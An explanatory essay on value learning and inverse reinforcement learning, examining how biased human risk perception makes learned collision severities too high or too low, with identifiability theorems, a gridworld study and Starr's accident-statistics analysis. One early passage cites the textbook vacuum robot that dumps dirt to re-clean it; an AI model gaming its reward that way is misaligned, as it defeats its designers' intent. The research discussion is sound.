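# Human risk perception biases in AI systems that learn values from behaviour

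## Risk, caution and learning values from behaviour

A worker steers an industrial robot arm by remote control while a computer records the movements, so that the arm can later do the job on its own. Whenever a colleague walks into the work area, the worker slows the arm down. The software that learns from the recording has to estimate how bad it would be for the arm to hit the colleague, even though the recording contains no collisions. Either the risk of a minor bump or the risk of a crushed skull would explain why the worker slowed the arm.

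Value learning is the area of AI research concerned with systems that infer what people want, and what they want to avoid, from evidence such as their behaviour. Caution is attractive evidence about harm because people show it before anything has gone wrong. But psychologists who study risk perception have found for half a century that people's sense of danger often departs from accident statistics, so a system that treats caution as a direct measure of harm will learn those biases too.

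### Why designers learn values from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise reward. Somebody has to supply the reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good or bad it is. In chess, the rule can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Household tasks are much harder. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, repeat an older complaint that the theory gives no guidance on what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A rule that looks sensible can also go wrong unexpectedly. In a standard textbook example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, and the robot scores highest by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again.

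The same problem arises in driving, which bears more directly on safety. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down how the different aims trade off. Few drivers could say how many seconds of delay a slightly larger gap to the car in front is worth to them, though they make this trade-off every day. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay in a series on the subject, argues more generally for using data, because small errors in a specification can lead to bad results and machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space.

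The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, producing behaviour from a reward function. An IRL system starts with records of the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person it learns from, and guesses a reward function. It then computes how someone with those values would act, compares the result with the records, and adjusts the guess until the two agree.

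This requires more than copying behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A system that only copies the expert learns which way the expert turned at each junction, but one that infers the expert's reasons, such as saving time or avoiding hills, can plan a trip the expert never made. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of does roughly this for Google Maps. It inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

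A small example shows where the numbers come from. A commuter can walk to work over a steep hill in 10 minutes or around it in 12, and she always goes around. If time and effort are all she cares about, she must dislike the climb at least as much as 2 extra minutes of walking. One week, roadworks stretch the flat route to 18 minutes, and she takes the hill. She therefore dislikes the climb no more than 8 extra minutes of walking. A few more disruptions would narrow the range further. The estimate depends on her choosing the hill at least once. If she had gone around every time, the observer would know only that she dislikes the climb.

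Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with an agent on a grid. From any starting point, the agent takes the shortest path to a square, x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less, and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. The observer can't tell which explanation is right from the original layout, and has to move the walls to find out. If the agent heads for y when x is 11 or more steps away and y is 4 or fewer, the observer learns that y has value and roughly how it compares with x.

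### Hazard, probability, severity, risk and care

Everyday talk about danger often mixes up hazard, severity and risk, which a learning system has to distinguish. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a cliff edge, a pesticide or a moving robot arm. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), the text of a European Commission proposal for machinery rules, defines it as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, however likely it is. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which is also how the European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act defines it. A loose cable that trips somebody every month and a press that kills somebody once in a century might have similar calculated risks, although the harm from the press is far more severe.

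Care is effort that lowers the probability of harm, such as slowing down, checking twice or staying away. The opening example is slightly imperfect because slowing a robot arm also makes any collision less severe, whereas checking a sensor before starting up changes only the probability of harm. Care is informative because it takes effort, and people will take an effortless precaution against almost anything.

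A robot's reward function should encode only the severity of a collision. When planning, the robot estimates how likely each movement is to cause a collision and weighs that probability against the severity it has learned. If the learned severity already reflects a person's sense of how likely a collision is, the robot counts the probability twice.

### Why avoidance alone does not reveal severity

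On a building site, people walk around both a deep puddle and an open lift shaft. An observer who records a thousand walks sees nobody step into either. Severities of 10 and 10,000 for the shaft both fit this record, so it sets a lower limit on the severity but no upper limit. The commuter's hill raised the same problem, but roadworks could make the hill worth choosing, and no blocked route will ever do that for the shaft.

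Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour from an expert who never slips, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Real people do slip, and many IRL methods model this by assuming that the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In principle, the rate of slips then carries information about severity, but in practice serious slips are too rare to provide it. With β set to 1 and a safe alternative worth 0, people would choose an option worth −10 about once in 22,000 tries and one worth −20 about once in 485 million, so a thousand recorded walks will most likely contain neither.

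Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, apply this to robots that work close to people. They argue that IRL often cannot distinguish a catastrophic event from a merely undesirable one, because so many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

A robot can behave like the expert without knowing the exact severity of a collision, as long as it faces the choices the expert faced. Abbeel and Ng's method performs close to the expert's level, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. But Rawat and Rust show that reward functions which fit the observed behaviour equally well can call for different behaviour once the workings of the environment change. Suppose somebody rearranges the factory floor, and the arm can now save 30 seconds by swinging past an occupied workbench, with a 1 in 10,000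 chance of hitting the person there. A system that has learned to treat a collision as less bad than 300,000 seconds of delay, about three and a half days, will take the shortcut every time.

Guessing conservatively can also cause problems. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes errors in both directions. Some systems learn to avoid every state the demonstrators did not visit, which can make a robot nearly useless in a new building. Others become more willing to cross states whose safety is very uncertain when the expected reward beyond them is high.

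*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) offers a more hopeful view. It accepts that people never get to show their attitude to most outcomes, including novel catastrophes, but argues that a system can infer many of those attitudes from values it already knows. For example, we can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom without ever seeing them flee from one, because scorpions threaten health and people value health. This seems right about which outcomes people want to avoid, but it helps less with how strongly they want to avoid them. The system still needs some kind of evidence about how much weight people give health and life relative to convenience.

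### Care as an extra signal

Hanslope and Aitchison propose looking at how people behave near the hazard, as well as whether they end up in it. People become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. Someone walking past the puddle just steps around it, while someone walking past the shaft slows down, keeps well away from it and perhaps looks for a barrier. Both stay out, but the difference in effort is visible without an accident. Hanslope and Aitchison tried the idea in a small simulated world with a cliff along one side.

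Hanslope and Aitchison compare it with the way young animals learn. An infant animal that sees its parent react with fear to a predator learns to fear the predator, often after a single occasion and without seeing it catch anything. They cite psychological research on this kind of learning in animals and children.

A result by Amin and Singh helps explain why an agent's caution can reveal the size of its rewards. They prove that an experimenter with complete control over an agent's surroundings can measure its rewards as precisely as desired, up to the choice of units, provided the agent is not indifferent to everything. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. For each other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble with probability α of the worst state and 1 − α of the best. The α at which the agent switches from gambling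 to staying shows how much the state is worth. If the agent switches when α passes 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1.

No one can run that experiment with real injuries, but a worker who slows a robot arm comes fairly close to running it voluntarily, by giving up a few seconds of work to change the odds of a collision. How much time the worker gives up, and for how large a change in the odds, is some evidence of how bad the collision would be.

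### What care reflects besides severity

Amin and Singh's agent knows the odds of each gamble and weighs them correctly, but the worker may do neither. The worker's decision to slow the arm depends on how likely they *believe* a collision is and on how the thought of one feels. An operator who greatly overestimates the chance of a collision may slow the arm by the same amount as a colleague who has the odds right but considers collisions much worse. Similarly, the young animal learns its parent's fear whether or not that fear is well founded.

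De Font-Reaulx gives an everyday example of the same confusion. A shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call "a strong identifying assumption". Beliefs can instead be learned from behaviour, but only if the values are already known. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because there is little doubt that servers want to win. With caution around hazards, beliefs and severity are usually both unknown.

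The worker may also slow down because a site rule requires it or a supervisor is watching. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes more generally that when a model omits something relevant, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints. The underlying fault is misspecification, a mismatch between how the learner assumes people choose and how they do choose. Preferring simple explanations does not fix it. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a system cannot determine the reward from behaviour alone without a correct account of how people get from values to actions.

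A system that learns values from behaviour has to account for people's errors, and errors about danger are often systematic, so they don't average out over many demonstrators. Dread is a gut-level fear of a hazard, associated in surveys with harm that is catastrophic, fatal or uncontrollable. If most of a workforce dreads robot arms more than the odds and injuries warrant, recording more workers only makes the system more certain of an inflated estimate of how bad a collision would be. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little or no weight to how likely it is, so a one-in-a-million chance can prompt nearly as much care as a one-in-a-thousand chance. A learner that assumes people weigh the odds can explain that care by inferring that the outcome is enormously severe. Normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard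 because earlier departures did no visible harm, lowers the estimate. An operator who has swung the arm past colleagues at full speed for two years without touching anyone no longer slows down, and a system trained on that operator's recordings would treat a collision as a minor harm.

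## What carefulness reveals in theory when people misjudge risk

Hanslope and Aitchison showed in a simulation that a demonstrator's care can reveal how bad an outcome is, but their demonstrators knew the odds, and real ones often don't. A calculation with a single decision shows how a demonstrator's mistaken belief about the odds leads the system to misestimate the outcome's severity. Theorems about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then explain why more recordings of the same people would not expose the mistake.

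### The carefulness gridworld

The simulation takes place in a four-by-six gridworld, a map on which an agent moves one square at a time. A cliff runs along one edge, and the goal is at the end of the cliff. Reaching the goal ends the run with a medium reward, and falling off the cliff ends it with a very large penalty. The other squares carry no reward or penalty of their own, but each move incurs a small penalty.

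For each move, the agent chooses a direction and a level of care, c. It goes where it intended with probability 1 − 2^−c and otherwise slips in a random direction, so each extra level halves the chance of a slip. The agent slips on half of its moves at level 1 and on about one in 1,000 at level 10. The penalty for a move rises linearly with c, so the tenth level adds the same penalty as the first but prevents far fewer slips.

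Hanslope and Aitchison gave the agent 14 levels of care and computed its best strategy. The agent takes more care near the cliff and often moves away from the edge. They recorded 100 runs of this strategy from random starting squares and passed them to an IRL system. They also gave the system a description of how slips work and the penalty for each level of care. The system looked for values for the squares that would make the recorded strategy the best one, and it recovered the severity of the fall.

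They also made a version for people to play. The player steers with the arrow keys and holds a key down longer to take more care, which uses up more of a starting score of 200. One of the two authors played ten runs. Human play is inconsistent, so they dropped the requirement that every move be optimal and instead penalised a set of values whenever it made the player's moves look worse than the alternatives. The learned values varied considerably, probably because there were only ten runs, but the value for the cliff was again a severe loss.

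For comparison, an established IRL method was tested in a version of the world without levels of care. Given 10,000 runs, it located both the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.

### Limits of the experiment

Ten careful runs beat 10,000 ordinary ones, but the ordinary runs took place in a world with no slips. An agent that never slips can walk safely along the cliff edge, so it has no reason to keep its distance. Like the people who walk around the lift shaft, it reveals almost nothing about how bad a fall would be. A fairer comparison would use an agent that walks on the same slippery ground but can't adjust its care. That agent would still take detours away from the edge, and a detour, like extra care, is a sacrifice made for safety. Some of the advantage that Hanslope and Aitchison found may therefore come from the slippery ground rather than the levels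 of care.

Many penalties can fit the same behaviour, so the size of the learned penalty depends partly on how the system chooses among them. For the computer-generated runs, it made the expert's actions beat the next-best actions by as wide a margin as possible, with rewards capped at 1,000. The method includes an optional term that favours reward functions with many zeros, but Hanslope and Aitchison switched it off. An objective like this tends to make values as large as the constraints allow. Where the expert used less than the maximum care, its choice not to go one level higher puts an upper limit on the penalty. Where it used the maximum, its behaviour gives no such limit, and the reward cap may have partly determined the penalty's size. Results with several caps would have settled this, but Hanslope and Aitchison report only one.

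The most important limitation here is that both demonstrators understood the danger. The computer expert used the true slip probabilities, and the human player knew the environment and the best strategy, so neither had any reason to fear the cliff more than the risk warranted.

Hanslope and Aitchison named robot simulators as the next step, along with inferring how careful people are from real behaviour, such as their speed. No direct follow-up seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is probably *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025), which estimates risk from videos of people. It uses the regions people avoid and subtle cues such as detours, combined with prior knowledge from vision and language models about which objects are dangerous together.

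### A one-step model of care

The effect of a mistaken belief is easiest to see with only one decision. Take the worker who steers a robot arm past a colleague. The worker chooses a level of care c, which can now be any number from zero upwards, to minimise

k·c + p·w·2^−c·L

Here k is the cost of one level of care, p is the worker's estimate of the probability of a collision if they take no care, and L is the true loss from a collision. The weight the worker gives that loss is w, which equals 1 for a worker who weighs the loss at its true size and is higher for one who gives it extra weight out of dread.

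The worker should add care until a little more would cost as much as it saves. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

2^c = 0.693 × p·w·L / k

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The learner works backwards from the care it observes. If it assumes that the worker knows the true probability and feels no special dread, it infers a loss of (assumed k × 2^c) / (0.693 × true p). Substituting the worker's actual choice of c gives

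inferred L = (assumed k / true k) × (perceived p / true p) × w × L

Everything in front of the final L is the distortion factor, the ratio of inferred to true severity. The worker's error about the odds carries over in full to the learned severity.

Suppose each level of care adds 0.1 seconds to a pass of the arm, and one careless pass in ten would hit the colleague. The collision is a minor bump that delays work by 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). The learner has the correct figure for the time that care adds. The table shows what it infers from five workers.

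| Worker | Collision probability the worker expects without care | Care chosen | Loss the learner infers (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the odds right, no dread | 0.1 | 9.4 | 1,000 |
| Overrates the odds eightfold | 0.8 | 12.4 | 8,000 |
| Underrates the odds eightfold | 0.0125 | 6.4 | 125 |
| Has the odds right, dread gives the loss eight times its weight | 0.1 | 12.4 | 8,000 |
| Underrates the odds a thousandfold | 0.0001 | 0 | At most 1.4 |

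A worker who overestimates the odds of a collision eightfold behaves exactly like one who judges them correctly but dreads the collision eight times as much. Both also behave like a calm, well-informed worker who really would lose 8,000 seconds in a collision. The worker's decision depends only on the product of p, w and L, so observing this decision cannot separate them, however many times it is repeated.

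The differences in behaviour are small. The eightfold error adds three levels of care, or 0.3 seconds, to a pass that already included almost a second of care. Each extra level doubles the inferred severity, so the method is very sensitive to how the learner measures care. If the learner judged care from the arm's speed and misread a pass by 0.1 seconds, its severity estimate would be wrong by a factor of two. Random misreadings should matter less as recordings accumulate, but more recordings would not correct a misreading that affects every pass in the same direction.

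Zero care gives the learner only an upper limit on how bad a collision is. The learner concludes that a collision is no worse than losing about 1.4 seconds, since otherwise even a little care would have been worthwhile. For the worker who underrates the odds a thousandfold, that limit is almost 700 times too low, and more recordings of the same careless passes would only reinforce it.

### When a distorted severity does damage

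A robot that learns the inflated figure of 8,000 seconds but uses the true odds will choose a care level of 12.4 on the same job, exactly as the worker did. The robot and the worker each waste 0.3 seconds per pass.

The problems start when the robot has to trade one hazard off against another. Suppose two kinds of accident are each as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, but workers overrate the odds of one eightfold and underrate the odds of the other eightfold. The robot learns severities of 8,000 and 125 seconds. It will then accept up to 64 times as high a probability of the underrated accident to avoid the overrated one, even if no worker has ever made or approved of such a trade.

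The rarer an accident is, the more probability neglect makes the learner exaggerate its severity. A worker might act as if the chance of a collision were one in ten, whatever it really is. If that is the true chance, the learner infers the correct severity of 1,000 seconds. If the true chance is one in 1,000, it infers 100,000 seconds from the same care.

Beliefs about how well precautions work also distort the inferred loss, by a factor that varies with the size of the true loss. Suppose the worker thinks each level of care cuts the risk to a quarter, when it only halves it. A careful worker with this belief stops early, at a level of 5.2, and the learner infers a loss of 54 seconds instead of 1,000. If the true loss were a million seconds, the learner would infer about 1,700. A thousandfold difference between two accidents would shrink to about thirtyfold. Overconfidence in precautions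 therefore makes the learner underestimate large losses by a greater factor than small ones.

The cost of care needs as much scrutiny as the odds, because the learner treats it as fixed and measures everything else in the formula against it. Rawat and Rust describe the same approach in economics, where an analyst assumes the reward for one "anchor" action is known and calculates the others from it. They call this assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, a worker paid by the hour may not mind losing a few seconds. If each level of care costs this worker a fifth of what the learner assumes, the learner will infer that a collision is five times as bad as it is.

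The learner can also be wrong about what people are able to do. Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL that a person may seem to have a strong preference against an action if the observer wrongly believes it was available. For example, if a robot arm has only one speed but the learner assumes operators can slow it down, every operator will look indifferent to collisions.

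Some evidence suggests that people do not weigh collisions by expected cost alone. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), ten people played a simulated driving game. A model that included each driver's attitude to risk fit their behaviour better than one based on minimising expected cost, especially where collisions were possible. The w in the formula is a crude stand-in for such attitudes. The better fit does not show whether the drivers misjudged the danger or simply cared more about avoiding the worst outcomes.

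### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Watching people in more situations may not solve the problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that seeing an agent in two sufficiently different environments reveals its rewards up to a constant, but this works only if the observer knows what the agent believes about both environments. A worker who overestimates the risk of collisions eightfold at one workbench may well do so at the next, and the observer will then infer the same wrong severity from both sets of recordings.

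Behaviour alone provides too little information to determine an agent's rewards and beliefs. On a map with 24 squares and four possible moves, a full record of how often the agent makes each move from each square contains 72 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 2,377 unknowns for the agent's rewards, its beliefs about where each move leads and how much it discounts the future, so the observer has to make assumptions to fill the gap.

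Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a broader result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces that behaviour. The proof is almost trivial, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

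On this view, many odd explanations fit the behaviour of someone who walks carefully along a cliff. The walker may want nothing and just happen to move that way, or may enjoy each careful step for its own sake. The walker may even want to fall but always choose the actions least likely to make that happen.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour a sensible explanation over these, though most people would reject these as contrived and choose the simplest sensible one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Explanations like "the walker wants nothing and moves like that" are about as short as any explanation can be, because they only have to describe the behaviour and add a few symbols. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds very little length, so a walker who wants to fall and always fails is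 about as simple as one who wants to live and succeeds.

They also argue, though they do not prove, that a realistic account of a person must be long, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

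A preference for short explanations may do harm when a learner interprets caution, because the learner will tend to mistake bias for value. For example, "the worker knows the odds and values avoiding a collision at 8,000" is shorter than "the worker overestimates the odds eightfold and values avoiding a collision at 1,000", since it needs one fewer number.

The theorem's conclusion is so extreme because it allows any planner. Nobody seriously believes that careful walkers want to fall. People guess each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient.

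This seems right, and it makes the problem of interpreting caution narrower than the theorem suggests. A designer can safely assume that workers dislike collisions, but it is much harder to find an assumption that determines whether a particular worker's three extra levels of care come from a false belief, dread or a sound judgement of the harm.

### Why a wrong model can look right

A system that learns values from behaviour gets no warning when its model of people is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when people do not choose in the way a method assumes, the method still infers a well-defined reward function, but that function might differ from the one they actually have.

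Steinhardt and Evans simulated this effect as data accumulates. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. One IRL model assumed that she chooses rationally apart from random noise. Each day she delayed, it wrongly assigned a higher probability to her not caring about the task, and by the sixth day that probability was very high. When she finally did the work, the estimate only returned to roughly where it had started, because the model attributed the whole episode to noise. A second model allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

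Checking predictions may not catch the error either. In another example, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. The mistaken theory that this person enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 per cent of their actions.

A system that learns from people's comparisons of options, rather than from their actions, still needs a model of how people make those comparisons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) examines systems that learn about danger by asking people which of two courses of action they prefer. The usual model of such comparisons implies that costs are spread symmetrically. Real safety costs can have a heavy tail, with a few outcomes far worse than the rest, because one failure leads to others. This mismatch makes the system underestimate the average cost and act too aggressively. The error comes entirely from the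 learner's model, so it would arise even if people judged every comparison well.

### How much damage a small error can do

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which errors the standard models can tolerate while still guaranteeing that the learned reward function has the same best strategies as the true one.

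A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour allows for no errors. The noisy model, in which people pick better options more often, works for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, such as someone who is clumsy or distracted. This does not include a worker who reliably uses a care level of 12.4 when 9.4 would be best, because this worker's most common choice is the wrong one.

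Skalse and Abate also proved that, under all the standard models, the learner gets this guarantee only if it has exactly the right probabilities for what follows each action. They expected nearly correct probabilities to lead to similar strategies, but left this for later work.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two functions at distance 0 rank all possible strategies in the same order, and two at distance 0.5 are nearly unrelated. If the assumed probabilities differ even slightly from the ones behind the behaviour, the learned reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same holds for any error in the discount rate, which measures how much less people value later outcomes than earlier ones.

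Suppose a manoeuvre causes harm once in 100 attempts, and a person behaves as if its average value is −10. One explanation is that they value harm at −1,000 and a safe outcome at 0. A bizarre alternative is that they value a safe outcome at −20 and harm at +980, which also averages −10. Both explanations lead to the same behaviour as long as the odds stay at one in 100. If the odds are really two in 100, the manoeuvre's average value is −20 under the first explanation and 0 under the second. With more extreme numbers, an even smaller error in the odds would have the same effect.

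A designer could exclude the bizarre alternative by requiring that safe outcomes carry no penalty. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is still allowed.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. They show that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of recordings there could be a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed one but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This demonstrator has a strong bias towards exactly the actions in the recordings, within a vanishingly narrow band around each. They consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a human bias like it.

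Hong and colleagues' positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise must not make it attractive again. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a better model lowers the limit on the error. They admit that the condition can fail, and give an example on a three-by-three grid.

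One test of the idea used simulated demonstrators who underestimated their chance of slipping, a misjudgement close to the kind that matters for caution. On an eight-by-four grid with lava traps, the agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a longer and more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. It had a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction. Demonstrators who thought slips were rarer than this went for the goal more readily. The error in the inferred reward increased gradually as their misjudgement grew.

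Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The more closely the learner's model of the players matched how they played, the more accurate the inferred reward became.

These results are encouraging for IRL in general, but they do not test whether a learner can infer how bad a loss is. In the gridworld, the learner knew that lava was worth 0 and only had to estimate the goal's value within a range of 1 to 4, so an eightfold error was impossible. In Lunar Lander, the learner inferred where the landing pad was, not how bad crashing is.

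The mathematical guarantee is also weakest where catastrophes are possible. When a person has mistaken beliefs about the odds, the limit on the error in the model of that person grows in proportion to the largest reward or penalty in the problem. With the gridworld's five actions and discount rate, the limit is 25,000 times the product of that largest value and the error in the probabilities. An error of 0.01 and a largest value of 3 give a limit of 750, on a scale where two similar patterns of behaviour would differ by much less than 1. The errors in the experiments were far smaller than this limit, but a designer could not rely on the guarantee alone.

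Skalse and Abate raise two further objections to Hong and colleagues' method. It measures how far apart the numbers in two reward functions are, but two functions with very similar numbers can still rank all strategies in opposite orders. It also assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

In the one-step model of care, small errors in the odds cause only small errors in the inferred severity, as the optimists expect. The model has only one unknown number, which leaves no room for bizarre alternatives. If the worker overrates the odds by 10 per cent, the inferred severity is 10 per cent too high. This is reassuring only if people's errors about danger are usually about that small.

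## What field records show about inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

Population-wide records, such as accident statistics, wages, travel figures and insurance sales, give some idea of how badly people misjudge danger. Decades before anyone built an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system, engineers and economists used such records to estimate how much risk people accept, and they ran into many of the same problems.

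### Starr's accident statistics

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr asked, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, how much society is willing to pay for safety. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and correction, so the death rates people lived with would show what they found acceptable. He was inferring preferences from what people did instead of surveying them, an approach known as revealed preference. In effect, he treated a whole country as the demonstrator whose behaviour a value-learning system observes.

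Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions Starr needed. The first was that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths from technology in public use. The second was that the preferences behind those patterns are "sufficiently enduring to permit their use for predictive purposes".

Starr estimated a death rate and a money value for each of several activities and plotted one against the other. He reported three findings:

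- People accept risks from voluntary activities that are roughly 1,000 times as high as those they accept from involuntary ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give skiing and food preservatives as examples of the two kinds.
- The acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
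- The death rate from disease seems to act as a yardstick for other risks. As car travel became safer, more people took it up, and the risk settled slightly below the death rate from disease.

If these rules had held up, a designer today could divide the accident rate on ski slopes by 1,000 to estimate the rate people would tolerate from a machine they had not chosen to be near.

### A second look at the same figures

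Otway and Cohen kept Starr's data and method but fitted the curves by computer. In the best fit for voluntary activities, accepted risk rose as benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities the power was about 6, so doubling the benefit multiplied it by about 64.

Starr plotted only four points for the involuntary curve: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary, and Otway and Cohen dropped it. They fitted their curve to the other three points and warned that moving any one of them would change the result greatly. It is also debatable whether driving and flying are involuntary risks.

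The factor of 1,000 also fails, because no single multiple describes the difference between the two curves. With powers of 1.8 and 6, the ratio between them shrinks about 18-fold each time the benefit doubles, and eventually the curves cross.

Electric power shows how much the results depended on judgement. Starr estimated its benefit at about $1,000 per person per year by asking how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the total output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries and got at most $100. They didn't claim their figure was the right one, but under Starr's cube rule, cutting the benefit tenfold cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap he found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

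Starr's other evidence for the cube rule came from miners, whose accident rates seemed to rise with the cube of their hourly wage. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for the work itself, and that people in safe jobs get paid too. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour, their estimate of basic pay in coal mining in 1967, the relationship between risk and the remaining pay became almost linear.

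Including basic pay in wages can make a proportional relationship between risk and bonus pay look curved. Suppose miners earn $2.00 an hour plus a bonus exactly proportional to their risk. If one earns $3.00 and another earns $4.00, the second has twice the bonus and runs twice the risk, but earns only a third more in total. An analyst who compares risk with total wages will conclude that risk is proportional to wages raised to the power of 2.4.

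Even the straight-line relationship between wages and danger is doubtful. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones but had fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting wages. Otway and Cohen also cite an earlier analysis that added other kinds of mining and more US states and found no good evidence of any relationship.

People had reasons to take up driving besides how its risk compared with the disease yardstick. Participation in car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

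Otway and Cohen acknowledge that Starr attached caveats to his results, and their complaint was partly about readers who treated his curves as laws of behaviour. The main difficulty was estimating what people gained by taking the risk, which can look easy; the death rates were better measured. A robot that learns from a worker's caution faces the same difficulty when it has to guess what a few seconds are worth to the worker.

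### Whether people chose the risks they lived with

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues raised the more basic objection that past behaviour shows what people want only if they understood the risk and had a real alternative. A driver whose car has weak brakes might not know they are weak, might not know that better ones exist, or might be unable to afford them. The accident statistics look the same in all three cases, and none of these cases shows that the driver finds the risk acceptable.

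Otway and Cohen also point out that accident records contain the actual level of risk, but people respond to the level they perceive, which nobody recorded. Starr himself noted that authorities or dogma can influence how much involuntary risk the public accepts.

Such doubts led Fischhoff and colleagues to ask people directly. According to Slovic and colleagues, these surveys consistently find that people consider the current risks of most activities too high. That would be strange if society had already reached what they call Starr's "essentially optimum" balance. The surveys do support Starr on one point, since people say they will tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. But respondents don't have to pay for the safety they ask for, so they may ask for more than they would buy. Wages are better evidence in this respect, because workers may accept lower pay for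 a safer job.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, together they earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies each year. Economists would say these workers value a statistical life at $10 million, which is the extra pay divided by the extra risk. The figure describes how the workers trade money against small changes in the chance of death, and does not mean that any of them has agreed to die for $10 million.

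Viscusi (1993), in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health*, gives the theory behind the calculation. Let U be a worker's well-being when healthy at a given wage, V the well-being when injured, and p the probability of injury. U′ and V′ are the gains in well-being from one more dollar in each condition. The extra pay a worker needs per unit of extra risk is

(U − V) / ((1 − p)·U′ + p·V′)

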